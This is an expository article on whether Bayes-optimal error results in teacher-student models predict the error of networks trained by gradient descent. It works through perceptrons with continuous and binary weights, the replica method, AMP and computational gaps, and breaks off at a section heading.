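# Whether Bayes-optimal results for teacher-student models say anything about networks trained by gradient descent

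## Teachers, students and the Bayes-optimal error

A teacher-student model is a mathematical setting for studying how neural networks learn from examples. One network, the teacher, has fixed, hidden weights and labels random inputs, often with some added noise. A second network, the student, has to reproduce the teacher's behaviour from these labelled examples alone. The lowest average test error that any learner could reach with a given number of examples is called the Bayes-optimal error. Researchers can often calculate it exactly in a teacher-student model because they chose the process that makes the labels, whereas nobody knows it for photographs or text.

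In practice, an engineer picks a training loss, and gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps that lower it. This produces one network, whereas the Bayes-optimal predictor averages the outputs of a distribution of networks. A formula for the error of that average might closely match the trained network's error, or it might only give a lower bound far below it.

The research programme grew out of the physics of disordered materials. In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) trace the teacher-student setting to Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida, who posed it in 1989 for the perceptron, a single artificial neuron that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. In 1992, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby gave a general treatment of learning curves, which plot test error against the number of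 examples. For decades the exact results concerned networks with a small, fixed number of hidden neurons. In *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024) recount that results for wide networks came much later.

### The posterior and the trained student

Let each input have d components, let n be the number of training examples, and write w* for the teacher's weights. Each label is

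y = f(x; w*) + noise,

where f is the function that the network computes and the noise has variance Δ (zero in a noiseless model). The teacher's weights come at random from a known distribution, the prior. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution over weights in the light of the training set D:

P(w | D) = P(w) × P(labels | inputs, w) / Z(D).

Z(D) makes the probabilities add up to one, and it matters again below. With Gaussian noise, the middle factor is large where the squared training error is small. Without noise, it is nonzero only for weights that reproduce every label, so the posterior is the prior restricted to those weights.

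A trained student takes the weights that minimise a loss, typically

(sum of squared training errors) + λ‖w‖²,

where λ sets the penalty on large weights and may be zero. This is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It is closer to the Bayesian recipe than it looks. If prior and noise are both Gaussian, and λ equals Δ divided by the prior variance, the minimum of this loss is the highest point of the posterior. The Bayes-optimal predictor uses an average over the posterior instead of its peak. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, a review of the field, note that the two hardly differ when examples far outnumber weights. When the numbers are comparable, they expect the peak to overfit crudely.

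### Why nothing beats the posterior mean

Fix a training set D and a test input x. Write t = f(x; w*) for the teacher's noiseless output, which is uncertain because w* is. Write m for the average of f(x; w) over weights w from the posterior. A learner has to output some number a that depends only on D and x. Its expected squared error splits in two:

E[(a − t)² | D] = (a − m)² + E[(t − m)² | D].

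The cross term drops out because m is the mean of t given D. The last term, which we call V, is the same for every learner, and the first is zero only when a = m, so the expected squared error is at least V. Averaging over training sets and test inputs preserves this inequality. So no learner, whatever its architecture or computing power, has a lower average squared error than the posterior mean. Random choices, such as the starting weights of gradient descent, do not help, because the inequality holds for each choice separately.

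The proof requires m to be the mean of t given D, which is true only if the calculation used the correct prior and the correct noise model. The expectation is also taken over teachers, so the Bayes-optimal error is a lower bound on the average error, and a student may well have a lower error on a particular teacher. For example, a learner that ignores the data and always outputs the same network does very badly on average, but it has no error on a teacher that happens to match that network.

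The prediction m averages the outputs of many networks. Barbier and colleagues note that the "plug-in" shortcut, which averages the weights instead and runs the resulting network, gives a larger squared error. For example, if the teacher outputs |w*·x|, the weights w and −w fit the data equally well. Under a symmetric prior, the averaged weights are then all zero, and a network with those weights outputs zero for every input. Averaging the outputs avoids this because w and −w give the same output. In a nonlinear model, then, m may not be the output of any single student, and a trained student might fall short of the optimum just because it is one network.

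### What a single posterior sample costs

Instead of averaging over the posterior, we can draw one student from it at random. Physicists often call this a Gibbs student, and its test error the Gibbs error. This error is exactly twice the optimum because, as Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron*, the unknown teacher has the same distribution, given the training set, as a student sampled from the posterior. The two are therefore exchangeable. This is the Nishimori identity, and *The committee machine* (2018) has a proof of a couple of lines. Drawing a teacher and then its labels gives the same joint distribution as drawing the labels first and then a teacher from the posterior.

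Now let t′ be the output of the sampled student. Given D, the outputs t and t′ are independent, with the same mean m and the same variance V, so

E[(t′ − t)² | D] = V + V = 2V.

If we average the outputs of s independent posterior samples, the sampling part of the error shrinks to V/s, so the total is V + V/s, or (s + 1)/s times the optimum. The error is 50 per cent above the optimum with two samples and 10 per cent above it with ten. Bendel, Ahmad and Schniter (2022), in *A Regularized Conditional GAN for Posterior Sampling in Image Recovery Problems*, prove this formula for image reconstruction, where the unknown is a picture instead of a set of weights. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) gives the factor of two, which is the case s = 1, for a teacher-student network. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width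 Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) derives the corresponding relation for wide networks that square their hidden neurons' inputs.

The identity is useful in both computation and proofs. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026), one posterior sample takes on the order of 100 seconds on a graphics processor, and computing m directly would need many samples for every training set. Drawing one sample per training set and halving its error gives the same answer with much less computation. *Geometric planted matchings in high dimensions* (2026), where the unknown is a hidden matching between data points, uses the factor of two in a proof to turn a statement about posterior samples into a limit on every possible estimator.

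The factor of two holds for squared error measured against noiseless labels. If the test labels carry fresh noise, both errors rise by Δ and the ratio falls below two, so Δ has to be subtracted from each error before the measured ratio can be interpreted. The ratio also changes for classification error. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1, the test measures the share of wrong answers, and the posterior gives probability p to the label +1. A majority vote over the posterior errs with probability min(p, 1 − p), and a single sample disagrees with the teacher with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.9, the majority vote errs 10 per cent of the time and the single sample 18 per cent. At p = 0.5, both err 50 per cent of the time.

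Bendel and colleagues use the formula as a diagnostic. They tune an image generator until the error of one output, divided by the error of an eight-output average, equals 16/9. True posterior samples must have this ratio, but other random predictors can have it too, if their scatter happens to equal the error of their mean. An argument that a training procedure samples the posterior should therefore also show that its predictions, averaged over many runs, have the Bayes-optimal error. Maillard and colleagues observed this for gradient descent in one noiseless model.

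### One weight, four observations

The smallest example shows most of what can happen. The teacher is a single number w* drawn from the normal distribution N(0, 1), every input equals 1, and there are four labels, each equal to w* plus noise of variance 1. Let S be the sum of the labels. The prior has the same weight as each label, so the posterior is normal with mean S/5 and variance 1/5. The table gives the expected squared distance from w*, first averaged over teachers and then for two particular teachers.

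| Student | Estimate | Average error | Error if w* = 0 | Error if w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | S/5 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Least squares, no penalty | S/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Least squares, λ = 1 | S/5 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Least squares, λ = 4 | S/8 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| One posterior sample | S/5 plus a random draw of variance 1/5 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

Plain least squares has a higher average error than the Bayes-optimal predictor. With the right penalty, least squares gives exactly the posterior mean without computing a posterior. With too large a penalty, it does worse than with none. The last two columns show why the average over teachers matters. When w* = 2, plain least squares beats the Bayes-optimal predictor, as it does whenever w* is more than 1.5 away from zero, which is the case for about 13 per cent of teachers.

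The λ = 4 row also describes the posterior mean of someone who wrongly believes that the noise variance is 4. That person's posterior has variance 0.5, so a sample from it has average error 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81, about 2.6 times the error of its mean. Zdeborová and Krzakala warn that the Nishimori identity typically fails when the prior or noise model is wrong, and here the ratio of the two errors is no longer two.

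Gradient descent on the unpenalised loss, starting at w = 0 and taking tiny steps, moves the weight towards S/4. The weight passes S/5, four fifths of the way there, at a time that is the same for every training set. Stopping at that time gives a Bayes-optimal student with error 0.20, while training to the end gives an error of 0.25. Whether this student reaches the Bayes-optimal error therefore depends on the penalty and the stopping time, not just on the use of gradient descent.

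### Many weights at once

The theory gets its sharp results from the high-dimensional limit, in which n and d grow without bound while their ratio α = n/d stays fixed. (Wide networks have on the order of d² weights, so the natural ratio for them is n/d².) The problem stays hard because the number of examples per weight never becomes large, but the error hardly depends on which teacher is drawn. In d independent copies of the one-weight problem, for example, the posterior mean is more accurate on some weights than on others, but for large d its average error per weight is near 0.20 for nearly every teacher. Physicists call such a quantity self-averaging. The exception for particular teachers then covers only those that do not look like draws from the prior, such as a teacher whose weights all equal 2.

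In this limit a few numbers summarise millions of weights. The main one is the overlap, the normalised inner product of student and teacher weights, which is 0 for unrelated networks and 1 for identical ones. In the copied problem a posterior sample has overlap 0.8 with the teacher. The squared distance between them is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 per weight, again twice the error of the posterior mean, which is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Barbier and colleagues prove more generally that in single-layer models the optimal error on the weights is the prior's mean square minus the typical overlap. For a perceptron, an overlap r means that student and teacher disagree on a fraction arccos(r)/π of new inputs, so at an overlap of 0.9 they still disagree on about 14 per cent. Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina (2026) use this formula for binary weights in *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural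 networks*.

The standard way to find the overlap without simulation is the replica method. It calculates the average of log Z(D) over teachers and training sets, from which the optimal errors follow. Averaging a logarithm is harder than averaging Z², Z³ and so on, because these powers are the normalisers for two, three or more copies of the student (the replicas) that share one training set. Physicists therefore calculate the average of Z^u for whole numbers u, extend the formula to u near zero, and use the fact that (Z^u − 1)/u tends to log Z as u tends to zero. They usually also assume that every pair of replicas has the same overlap, which is called replica symmetry. Under the Nishimori identity the teacher behaves like one more replica, which makes the algebra much simpler. The result is a function of one or a few overlaps, and the position of its highest peak gives the overlap of a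 posterior sample with the teacher.

The continuation to zero and the symmetry assumption are not rigorously justified, but the formulas derived from them have often proved correct. Barbier and colleagues proved replica formulas for a broad class of single-layer models, including some that had been conjectures for decades. In *Understanding Phase Transitions via Mutual Information and MMSE*, Reeves and Pfister (2019) outline their proof that the formula for the linear model is correct, which they say was unknown until recently. Maillard and colleagues call the method "heuristic but exact" but concede that a rigorous treatment remains elusive. Their formula for wide networks has a second derivation, which still relies on two unproved conjectures.

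The same calculation can handle trained students. Zdeborová and Krzakala explain this in terms of an inverse temperature β, the power to which the posterior is raised before it is renormalised. At β = 1 this gives the ordinary posterior. As β grows, the probability concentrates at the posterior's maximum, which for a suitable prior and noise model is the minimum of a training loss. A replica calculation at large β therefore predicts the test error of ERM. However, the Nishimori identity no longer applies, so the student-teacher and student-student overlaps become separate unknowns. *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (2025) proves these predictions for single-layer models with non-convex losses, as long as replica symmetry holds.

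Gradient descent may not reach the lowest point of a loss with many valleys, so a formula for that point does not necessarily describe the trained network. Malatesta and colleagues similarly point out that finding a student that fits the data is a different task from recovering the teacher, and that efficient algorithms may end up in regions of weights so rare that a posterior sample would almost never land there. The student that training finds can therefore have a different test error from a typical student that fits the data.

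### When the data suffice and algorithms do not

A new problem arises when the replica function has more than one peak. In the perceptron that Benatti and colleagues study, the labels alternate as the weighted sum grows, following a square wave of adjustable frequency. (The model is motivated by a quantum circuit that an ordinary computer can simulate.) At frequency 3, the function has one peak at an overlap of almost zero and, with enough data, another at high overlap. Below 3.21 examples per weight, the peak near zero overlap is higher. Just above that point, the other peak becomes higher, and a posterior sample's overlap jumps from 0.006 to 0.968 while its error rate drops from 50 to 19 per cent.

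The usual benchmark for what an efficient algorithm can achieve, as opposed to what the data permit, is approximate message passing (AMP). AMP keeps an estimate and an uncertainty for each weight. In each round it predicts the training labels from the current estimates, with a correction that removes feedback from the previous round. It then compares the predictions with the true labels and combines the resulting evidence about each weight with the prior. In the high-dimensional limit, a recursion for the overlap, called state evolution, tracks AMP's performance exactly. The fixed points of that recursion are the stationary points of the replica function. An AMP run that begins with no information starts near zero overlap, climbs to the first peak of this function and stays there, even if there is a higher peak at larger overlap.

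In the square-wave perceptron, AMP stays near chance error until the low peak vanishes, at roughly 40 examples per weight according to the large-frequency formula of Benatti and colleagues. The data already determine a good answer at 3.21 examples per weight. The sample sizes in between form a statistical-to-computational gap, or hard phase. There the low peak is a metastable state, meaning that it is no longer the most probable region under the posterior, but an algorithm can get stuck in it for a very long time.

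It is not known whether hard phases are hard for every efficient algorithm. Barbier and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that outperforms AMP in a hard phase and were inclined to conjecture that none exists. The conjecture needs at least a caveat about noise, because Maillard and colleagues cite a polynomial-time method that solves a noiseless single-neuron problem with fewer examples than AMP requires, although the method is not robust. AMP's threshold also does not automatically apply to gradient descent, because AMP uses the correct prior and noise model, while gradient descent on a standard loss has neither.

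### Four questions for a trained student

Comparing a Bayes-optimal result with a trained network can mean several things, and they are easy to run together. Four questions keep them apart.

- Does the optimum only bound the trained student? The proof above guarantees the bound on average over teachers from the prior, but a bound can be so loose that it tells us next to nothing about the student.
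- Does the student reach the optimum? If it does, one wants to know whether that took a tuned penalty, early stopping or an average over several runs.
- Does another solution of the same equations predict the student's error? The candidates include a metastable peak, the posterior-sample error at twice the optimum, and the calculation at a different temperature.
- Do thresholds or scaling exponents carry over? A student may have a larger error than the optimum and still begin to learn at the same sample size, or improve with the same power of n.

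Bayes-optimal theory by itself gives only a bound on how well trained networks can perform. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, derive Bayes-optimal limits for wide and deep networks that hold for any model trained on the same data, and they state that they make no theoretical claims about how learning proceeds during training. Answers to other questions about trained networks have to come from experiments or from a separate theory of the training algorithm.

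## The perceptron with continuous weights: ordinary classifiers come close to the optimum

The teacher in this case is a single neuron with d weights, which come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The inputs are Gaussian too, and the label of an input x is

y = sign(w*·x),

so a flat boundary through the origin separates the inputs labelled +1 from those labelled −1. The labels carry no noise. The student is also a single neuron, and the sampling ratio is α = n/d.

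Two features of this model favour trained students. First, it has no statistical-to-computational gap, so an efficient algorithm can reach the Bayes-optimal error. Second, the Bayes-optimal classifier is a perceptron. In the high-dimensional limit, the posterior distribution of w·x at a new input is a Gaussian centred on ŵ·x, where ŵ is the posterior mean of the weights. Because a Gaussian is symmetric, a majority vote over the posterior always gives the sign of ŵ·x. A trained student is therefore not at a disadvantage for being one network instead of an average of many.

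### From overlaps to error rates

The error rate is, as before, the angle between the student's and the teacher's weight vectors divided by π:

error = (1/π) arccos( w·w* / (‖w‖ ‖w*‖) ).

The length of the student's weight vector drops out, and the theory only has to supply the cosine of the angle.

For the Bayesian student, let q be the overlap between a posterior sample and the teacher. Two equations determine it:

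q = q̂/(1 + q̂) and q̂ = α I(q).

Here q̂ is the amount of evidence about each weight, in units where the prior counts as 1. In the one-weight example with four observations, q̂ was 4 and the overlap was 4/5. I(q) is the average evidence that one label adds. It depends on q because a label the student could already predict adds almost nothing. One can solve the two equations by starting at q = 0 and applying them in turn until q stops changing. The posterior mean has cosine √q with the teacher, so the Bayes-optimal error is (1/π) arccos √q. In *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) credit Manfred Opper and David Haussler with deriving this result in 1991, and Barbier and colleagues with proving it.

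With many examples per weight, I(q) is close to k/√(1 − q), with k ≈ 0.7206. The reason is that only a fraction of about √(1 − q) of the inputs fall where the label is still uncertain, but each of those pins down the boundary to within about √(1 − q), which is worth about 1/(1 − q) units of evidence. Putting this into the two equations gives √(1 − q) ≈ 1/(kα), and the error is then

√(1 − q)/π ≈ 0.4417/α.

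The trained student needs three numbers: the inner product of its weights with the teacher's, the length of its weight vector, and a quantity τ that measures how easily a single example can shift its output. The loss enters through a one-dimensional problem. Let z be the output that the student would give to a training example if training had left that example out. Including the example moves the output to the value u that minimises

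loss(u) + (u − z)²/(2τ).

The average sizes of these shifts determine the three numbers, which in turn determine the distribution of z, so the correct values must satisfy both relations at once. Physicists had obtained such equations with the replica method, and Aubin and colleagues proved them for convex losses with a penalty on squared length, using a comparison inequality for Gaussian processes. The equations depend on the teacher's prior only through its variance, so they predict the same student error for a teacher with weights ±1, although the Bayes-optimal error is then quite different.

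A convex loss with a positive penalty of this kind has a single minimum, so gradient descent with a suitable step size converges to it from any starting point. The equations therefore describe students trained to convergence, but not those whose training stopped early.

### How close the standard losses come

Aubin and colleagues compared three losses: the square loss (y − z)²/2, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yz)) and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yz), which support vector machines use. Here z is the student's output before the sign is taken. They trained students with d = 1000 using scikit-learn's standard routines and averaged over 20 samples. The results matched the theory so closely, over a wide range of α and penalties, that they left out the error bars, which were barely visible.

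When Aubin and colleagues chose the penalty strength λ with the lowest test error at each α, logistic regression had an error within about 0.00001 of the Bayes-optimal error, or about one extra mistake in 100,000 inputs. The best λ shrinks towards zero as α grows. Logistic regression never computes a posterior, and its loss contains no information about the teacher's prior. Aubin and colleagues call the result surprising and do not explain why the logistic loss in particular does so well.

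The hinge loss performs slightly worse. As the penalty vanishes, both the logistic and the hinge student converge to the maximum-margin classifier, which is the student whose boundary is farthest from the nearest training input among all those that get every training label right. Tuning the penalty makes the hinge student only slightly better than this classifier.

The table gives the error laws for large α, the error each law implies at α = 100, and the amount of data each student would need to match the Bayes-optimal error at α = 100.

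| Student | Error for large α | Error at α = 100 | α needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.4417/α | 0.44% | 100 |
| Maximum margin | 0.5005/α | 0.50% | 113 |
| One posterior sample | 0.625/α | 0.62% | 141 |
| Square loss, any fixed penalty | 0.2405/√α | 2.4% | about 3,000 |

The maximum-margin student's error is 13 per cent above the optimum however many examples there are, or equivalently, it needs 13 per cent more examples to reach the same error. Logistic regression with a tuned penalty must do at least as well, because tuning can choose a vanishing penalty, which gives the maximum-margin student. It cannot beat the optimum, so its error also falls as 1/α, with a constant between 0.4417 and 0.5005. The Bayesian calculation therefore gives the right scaling exponent for these trained students, and nearly the whole error curve when the penalty is tuned.

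### Why a random consistent student is only √2 worse

Since the labels carry no noise, a posterior sample is a random student from among those that reproduce every training label. It is too pessimistic a model of what training finds here, because even the untuned maximum-margin student has a lower error. The constant 0.625 in the sample's error is a classical result. A problem set from Leipzig University derives it by finding that, for large α, one minus the sample's overlap with the teacher is about 1.926/α², and putting this into the arccosine formula to get an error of 0.625/α. The Bayesian equations above give the same figure of 1.926, as 1/k².

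The ratio of 0.625 to 0.4417 is √2, whereas the factor for squared error is two. In the perceptron, the factor of two applies to the squared distance between the student's weights and the teacher's. The share of wrong labels is proportional to the angle between student and teacher, and a small angle is proportional to the distance. Doubling the squared distance therefore multiplies the error rate by √2.

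For a single input, the majority vote has error rate min(p, 1 − p) and a sample has error rate 2p(1 − p). The ratio of the sample's average error to the vote's is also √2 when α is large. When α is small, both students do little better than guessing, so the ratio is close to one. *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm* (1991), a technical report from the University of California, Santa Cruz, finds that the ratio also approaches √2 when the training labels are noisy.

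### A loss that reaches the optimum exactly

The small gap that remains for logistic regression raises the question of whether some other loss would close it. Aubin and colleagues construct one that does, and their proof goes through AMP. (A related algorithm is older: Opper and Winther, in *A mean field algorithm for Bayes learning in large feed-forward neural networks*, derived one for the perceptron and found excellent agreement between simulations and theory.)

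Let ω be AMP's current prediction for the teacher's output on a training example, and V its uncertainty. To take account of the label, the Bayesian version moves ω to the mean of the Gaussian N(ω, V) after cutting off the side that the label rules out. AMP can also minimise a training loss, and in that version it moves ω to the value u that minimises loss(u) + (u − ω)²/(2V). If a loss makes these two revisions identical for every ω, the two algorithms are the same algorithm. Solving for that loss gives

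loss(y, z) = −min over ω of [ (z − ω)²/(2V) + log Φ(yω/√V) ], with V = 1 − q,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and q the Bayes-optimal overlap at the given α. A similar calculation gives the penalty. For Gaussian weights of variance 1 it comes out as w²/2 per weight, the ordinary squared penalty with λ = 1, so only the loss is unusual. It is infinite for any misclassified training example, because the mean of a Gaussian cut off at zero always has the correct sign.

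The theorem combines this match with two earlier results: Bayesian AMP converges to the Bayes-optimal error, and a fixed point of the loss-minimising version satisfies the conditions for a stationary point of the training loss. The construction also assumes that certain functions of the teacher's distribution have concave logarithms. The new loss is not convex, so a stationary point might not be the lowest point, and an ordinary optimiser might end up elsewhere. Aubin and colleagues therefore tested the loss with L-BFGS-B, a standard gradient-based optimiser, at d = 1000 over ten random instances. The trained students had the Bayes-optimal error.

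But writing down the loss requires knowing the teacher's prior and labelling rule, and the loss also changes with α through V. Anyone with that knowledge could run Bayesian AMP directly, as Aubin and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem proves that minimising a loss can achieve optimal learning, but it does not establish how well a loss chosen without knowledge of the teacher will perform.

### Where the closeness fails

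The square loss fails even with the best penalty. It fits a linear function to labels that are ±1, and the sign function is only partly linear. For a standard normal z,

sign(z) = √(2/π) z + remainder,

where the remainder is uncorrelated with z and has variance 1 − 2/π, about 0.36. For a linear fit, this remainder acts as noise. The square loss thus turns a problem with exact labels into one with noisy measurements, and the squared error of the weights falls only as 1/α, instead of the 1/α² of the Bayesian student. The angle is the square root of that, which gives the 1/√α in the table.

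This view also explains why Aubin and colleagues found numerically that the best penalty for the square loss is about 0.5708 at every α. That number is π/2 − 1, the variance of the remainder divided by that of the linear part. A Bayesian who believed that the labels were a linear function plus Gaussian noise would use the same penalty. That model of the labels is wrong, so the student remains far from the optimum even with the best penalty.

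Without a penalty, the square loss also has a peak in its error at α = 1. The exact formula of Aubin and colleagues gives an error of 34 per cent at α = 0.5, 50 per cent at α = 1 and 21 per cent at α = 2. At α = 1 there are as many examples as weights, and the only exact fit to the labels has very large weights that mostly reflect the remainder. A fixed penalty of moderate size removes the peak.

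The logistic and hinge losses lose their good scaling if the penalty λ stays fixed while the data grow. Both losses depend on the length of the weight vector as well as its direction, because longer weights make the output change more sharply across the boundary. In the maximum-margin solution, the length grows in proportion to α, so the sharpness keeps pace with the precision of the data. A fixed λ keeps the weights shorter. If a user tunes λ once on a small data set and then keeps it, the ratio of the classifier's error to the optimal error will therefore grow as data are added.

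A worse failure occurs when the student cannot represent the teacher. In the "rectangle door" model, the teacher's label is

y = sign(|w*·x|/√d − 0.6745),

so the inputs labelled −1 fill a slab around the origin and those labelled +1 lie outside it on both sides. The constant makes the two labels equally common. Replacing x by −x leaves the label unchanged but flips the output of a linear student, which is therefore wrong on exactly half of all inputs whatever its weights. Aubin and colleagues show that the Bayes-optimal error stays at 50 per cent up to α ≈ 1.393 and then falls towards zero. Logistic regression stays at 50 per cent for every α and every penalty. The Bayes-optimal error is still a valid lower bound here, but it gives no idea of the student's error, and the threshold at 1.393 means nothing for this student. A student with a suitable hidden layer might do better, but Aubin and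 colleagues did not train one.

### What uniform bounds miss

For the matched perceptron, the Bayesian calculation predicts the performance of trained students much better than several standard tools of learning theory. A uniform-convergence bound limits the difference between training and test error for all possible weights at once. The classical bound for a perceptron, based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, limits this difference to a constant times √(d/n). The training error can be zero here, so the bound on the test error is of order 1/√α. A refinement based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the student could fit random labels, gives the same rate. As Aubin and colleagues note, no uniform bound can improve on this rate, because an earlier replica calculation found weights for which the difference is of order 1/√α. A uniform bound has to cover these weights even though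 training does not end at them.

Margin-based bounds do even worse here, although they should in principle suit the maximum-margin student. The main term of the bound is 4√(s/α), where s is the student's mean squared weight. Since s grows as 0.99α², the bound increases with more data. At α = 100 the bound on the error rate is about 40, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The true error rate is 0.005.

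The comparison is a little unfair to learning theory as a whole, because a sharper classical bound exists for students that make no training errors. It falls as (log α)/α, which is nearly the right rate. But it covers every such student, so it is the same for the maximum-margin classifier as for a random consistent one, and its constant is far too large to predict an actual error.

### Three classes, and labels that are partly random

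Most classification tasks have more than two classes. Cornacchia, Mignacco and colleagues (2022), in *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron*, give the teacher one weight vector per class and label each input with the class whose vector has the largest inner product with it. The overlaps become small matrices, but the calculation is otherwise similar. For three classes and Gaussian weights, they find the same pattern as for two. With a tuned penalty, minimising the cross-entropy, the multi-class version of the logistic loss, gives an error close to the optimum, while the square loss still gives a clearly higher error. Simulations at d = 1000 agree with the theory.

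The large-α results are less complete. The Bayes-optimal error again falls as 1/α, and Cornacchia and colleagues report that the error of students with the penalty fixed at λ = 1 falls as about 1/√α. They leave open whether tuning the penalty restores the 1/α rate with more than two classes. In their simulations, the best λ for cross-entropy was near 0.01 at every α they tried, so there was little sign that it shrinks as α grows, as it does in the two-class case, where this shrinking matters for the rate.

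Wrong labels make a bigger difference. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies training data in which most of the labels come from a perceptron teacher (the "rules") and a fraction ε are random (the "facts"). The student has to learn the rule and also reproduce the random labels. For learning the rule, this is equivalent to flipping each of the teacher's labels with probability ε/2.

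The table compares the trained students' error on the rule with the Bayes-optimal error when ε = 0.1 and α ≈ 2.2. Each student uses the penalty that gives it the lowest test error.

| Student | Error on the rule | Excess over the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.2008 | |
| Hinge loss, wide ReLU student | 0.2031 | 1.1% |
| Square loss, linear student | 0.2084 | 3.8% |
| Hinge loss, linear student | 0.2094 | 4.3% |

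The wide ReLU student has an infinitely wide hidden layer with fixed random weights, and only its last layer learns. It comes closer to the optimum than the linear student, even though the linear student has the teacher's architecture. In the theory, random inputs in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the nonlinear part of the hidden layer lets the student change its output at one training input with almost no effect on its output at the others. The student can then fit a random label without turning its decision boundary much. With the square loss this makes no difference, and the wide student's best error is also 0.2084.

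All these students are within 5 per cent of the optimum, but they do not stay this close as the amount of data grows. Farné and colleagues derive a Bayes-optimal error of order 1/α for every ε below 1, and an error of order 1/√α for the square loss. At ε = 0.1, their formulas give about 0.67/α and 0.31/√α. At α = 100, the optimal error is therefore 0.7 per cent and the square-loss error is 3.1 per cent, which is more than four times the optimum rather than 4 per cent above it.

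The hinge loss has the optimal rate when all labels are correct but seems to lose it if any are random. Farné and colleagues conjecture from numerical solutions that its error falls as 1/√α for every ε above zero, whatever the penalty. This is probably because the loss on a mislabelled example grows with the length of the weights, so the weights cannot keep growing with α as they do for clean data. The Bayesian calculation allows for the chance that a label is random, so an example far on the wrong side of the boundary hardly affects the result.

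They add that a loss built to match Bayesian AMP, as in the theorem above, would also achieve the 1/α rate in this model, but that its student could not memorise the random labels. It is an open question whether any network can do both.

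## The perceptron with binary weights: the optimum is zero error but hard to reach

This teacher differs from the last one only in its weights, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The inputs are still Gaussian, the label is the sign of w*·x without noise, and α is n/d. Unless stated otherwise, the student's weights are also ±1.

There are only 2^d possible teachers, so a student can get every weight exactly right. Identifying the teacher takes d bits and each label carries at most one, so α must be at least 1. According to the replica method, exact recovery becomes possible at α ≈ 1.249, where the Bayes-optimal error jumps from about 19 per cent to zero. Géza Györgyi predicted the jump in 1990, and Barbier and colleagues later proved the formula that gives it. They located the jump by evaluating the formula numerically, without rigorously bounding the numerical error, and some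 papers put it at 1.245 instead.

### Why the error jumps

A counting argument shows where the jump comes from. The number of students with overlap r is about exp(d s(r)), where

s(r) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), with p = (1 + r)/2,

and p is the fraction of weights that agree with the teacher's. Such a student disagrees with the teacher on a fraction arccos(r)/π of inputs. The expected number of students at overlap r that fit all αd training labels is therefore about

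exp( d [ s(r) + α log(1 − arccos(r)/π) ] ).

The first term in the bracket is the entropy of the wrong students, of which there are many. The second is the reduction from requiring them to fit the labels, and its size grows with α. Both terms are zero at r = 1, where only the teacher remains. Once α exceeds about 1.448, the bracket is negative at every overlap below 1. The last wrong students to be eliminated have an overlap of about 0.7 and still mislabel about a quarter of all inputs, so the error jumps to zero.

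The count proves that 1.448 is enough data, but the true threshold is lower. A few unusual training sets leave huge numbers of wrong students and inflate the average. The replica method instead averages the logarithm of the number of wrong students, which describes a typical training set. This average reaches zero at 1.249. *The Dynamics of a Genetic Algorithm for a Simple Learning Problem* describes the same transition, beyond which only the teacher's weights fit the training set.

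### Where AMP stalls

The equations for the overlap q of a posterior sample are almost those of the last section. The evidence per weight is again q̂ = α I(q), but the prior now gives

q = E[ tanh(q̂ + √q̂ z) ], with z drawn from N(0, 1).

With Gaussian weights, the remaining uncertainty 1 − q was 1/(1 + q̂), but with binary weights it shrinks exponentially as q̂ grows. Better estimates make each new label more informative, and with binary weights this feedback can push q all the way to 1. The value q = 1 therefore solves the equations at every positive α, but an algorithm that starts at q = 0 reaches it only if there is no smaller solution. The smaller solution disappears at α ≈ 1.493, which Barbier and colleagues identify as the point where AMP begins to recover the teacher.

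The model's statistical-to-computational gap lies between 1.249 and 1.493. In this range, the teacher is the only student that fits, and a search through all 2^d candidates would find it, but no known efficient algorithm does. The value 1.493 appeared in the literature long before anyone gave it an algorithmic meaning. Barbier and colleagues recall that one early study instead found metastable states up to at least 1.628 and speculated that sampling methods would fail below that value. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* compares the jump to a first-order transition in a solid, with metastable states and hysteresis, meaning that the outcome depends on the starting point.

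The table gives the error rates that follow from these equations. The rounded student takes the sign of each weight in AMP's estimate. The logistic student has real-valued weights and a tuned penalty, and its error is the same as it was with the Gaussian teacher in the last section.

| Student | α = 1 | α = 1.3 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 23% | 0 | 0 |
| AMP | 23% | 18% | 0 |
| AMP, rounded to ±1 | 26% | 20% | 0 |
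| Logistic regression | 25% | 22% | 21% |
| One posterior sample | 31% | 0 | 0 |

At α = 1, logistic regression is within about two percentage points of the optimum. At α = 1.5 it mislabels a fifth of inputs, although AMP makes no errors on the same data. Barbier and colleagues also ran tuned logistic regression on a simulated training set and found that it did not match AMP. The lower bound is still valid above α = 1.249, but it is zero there, and no error rate can be negative anyway.

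### Isolated students and dense clusters

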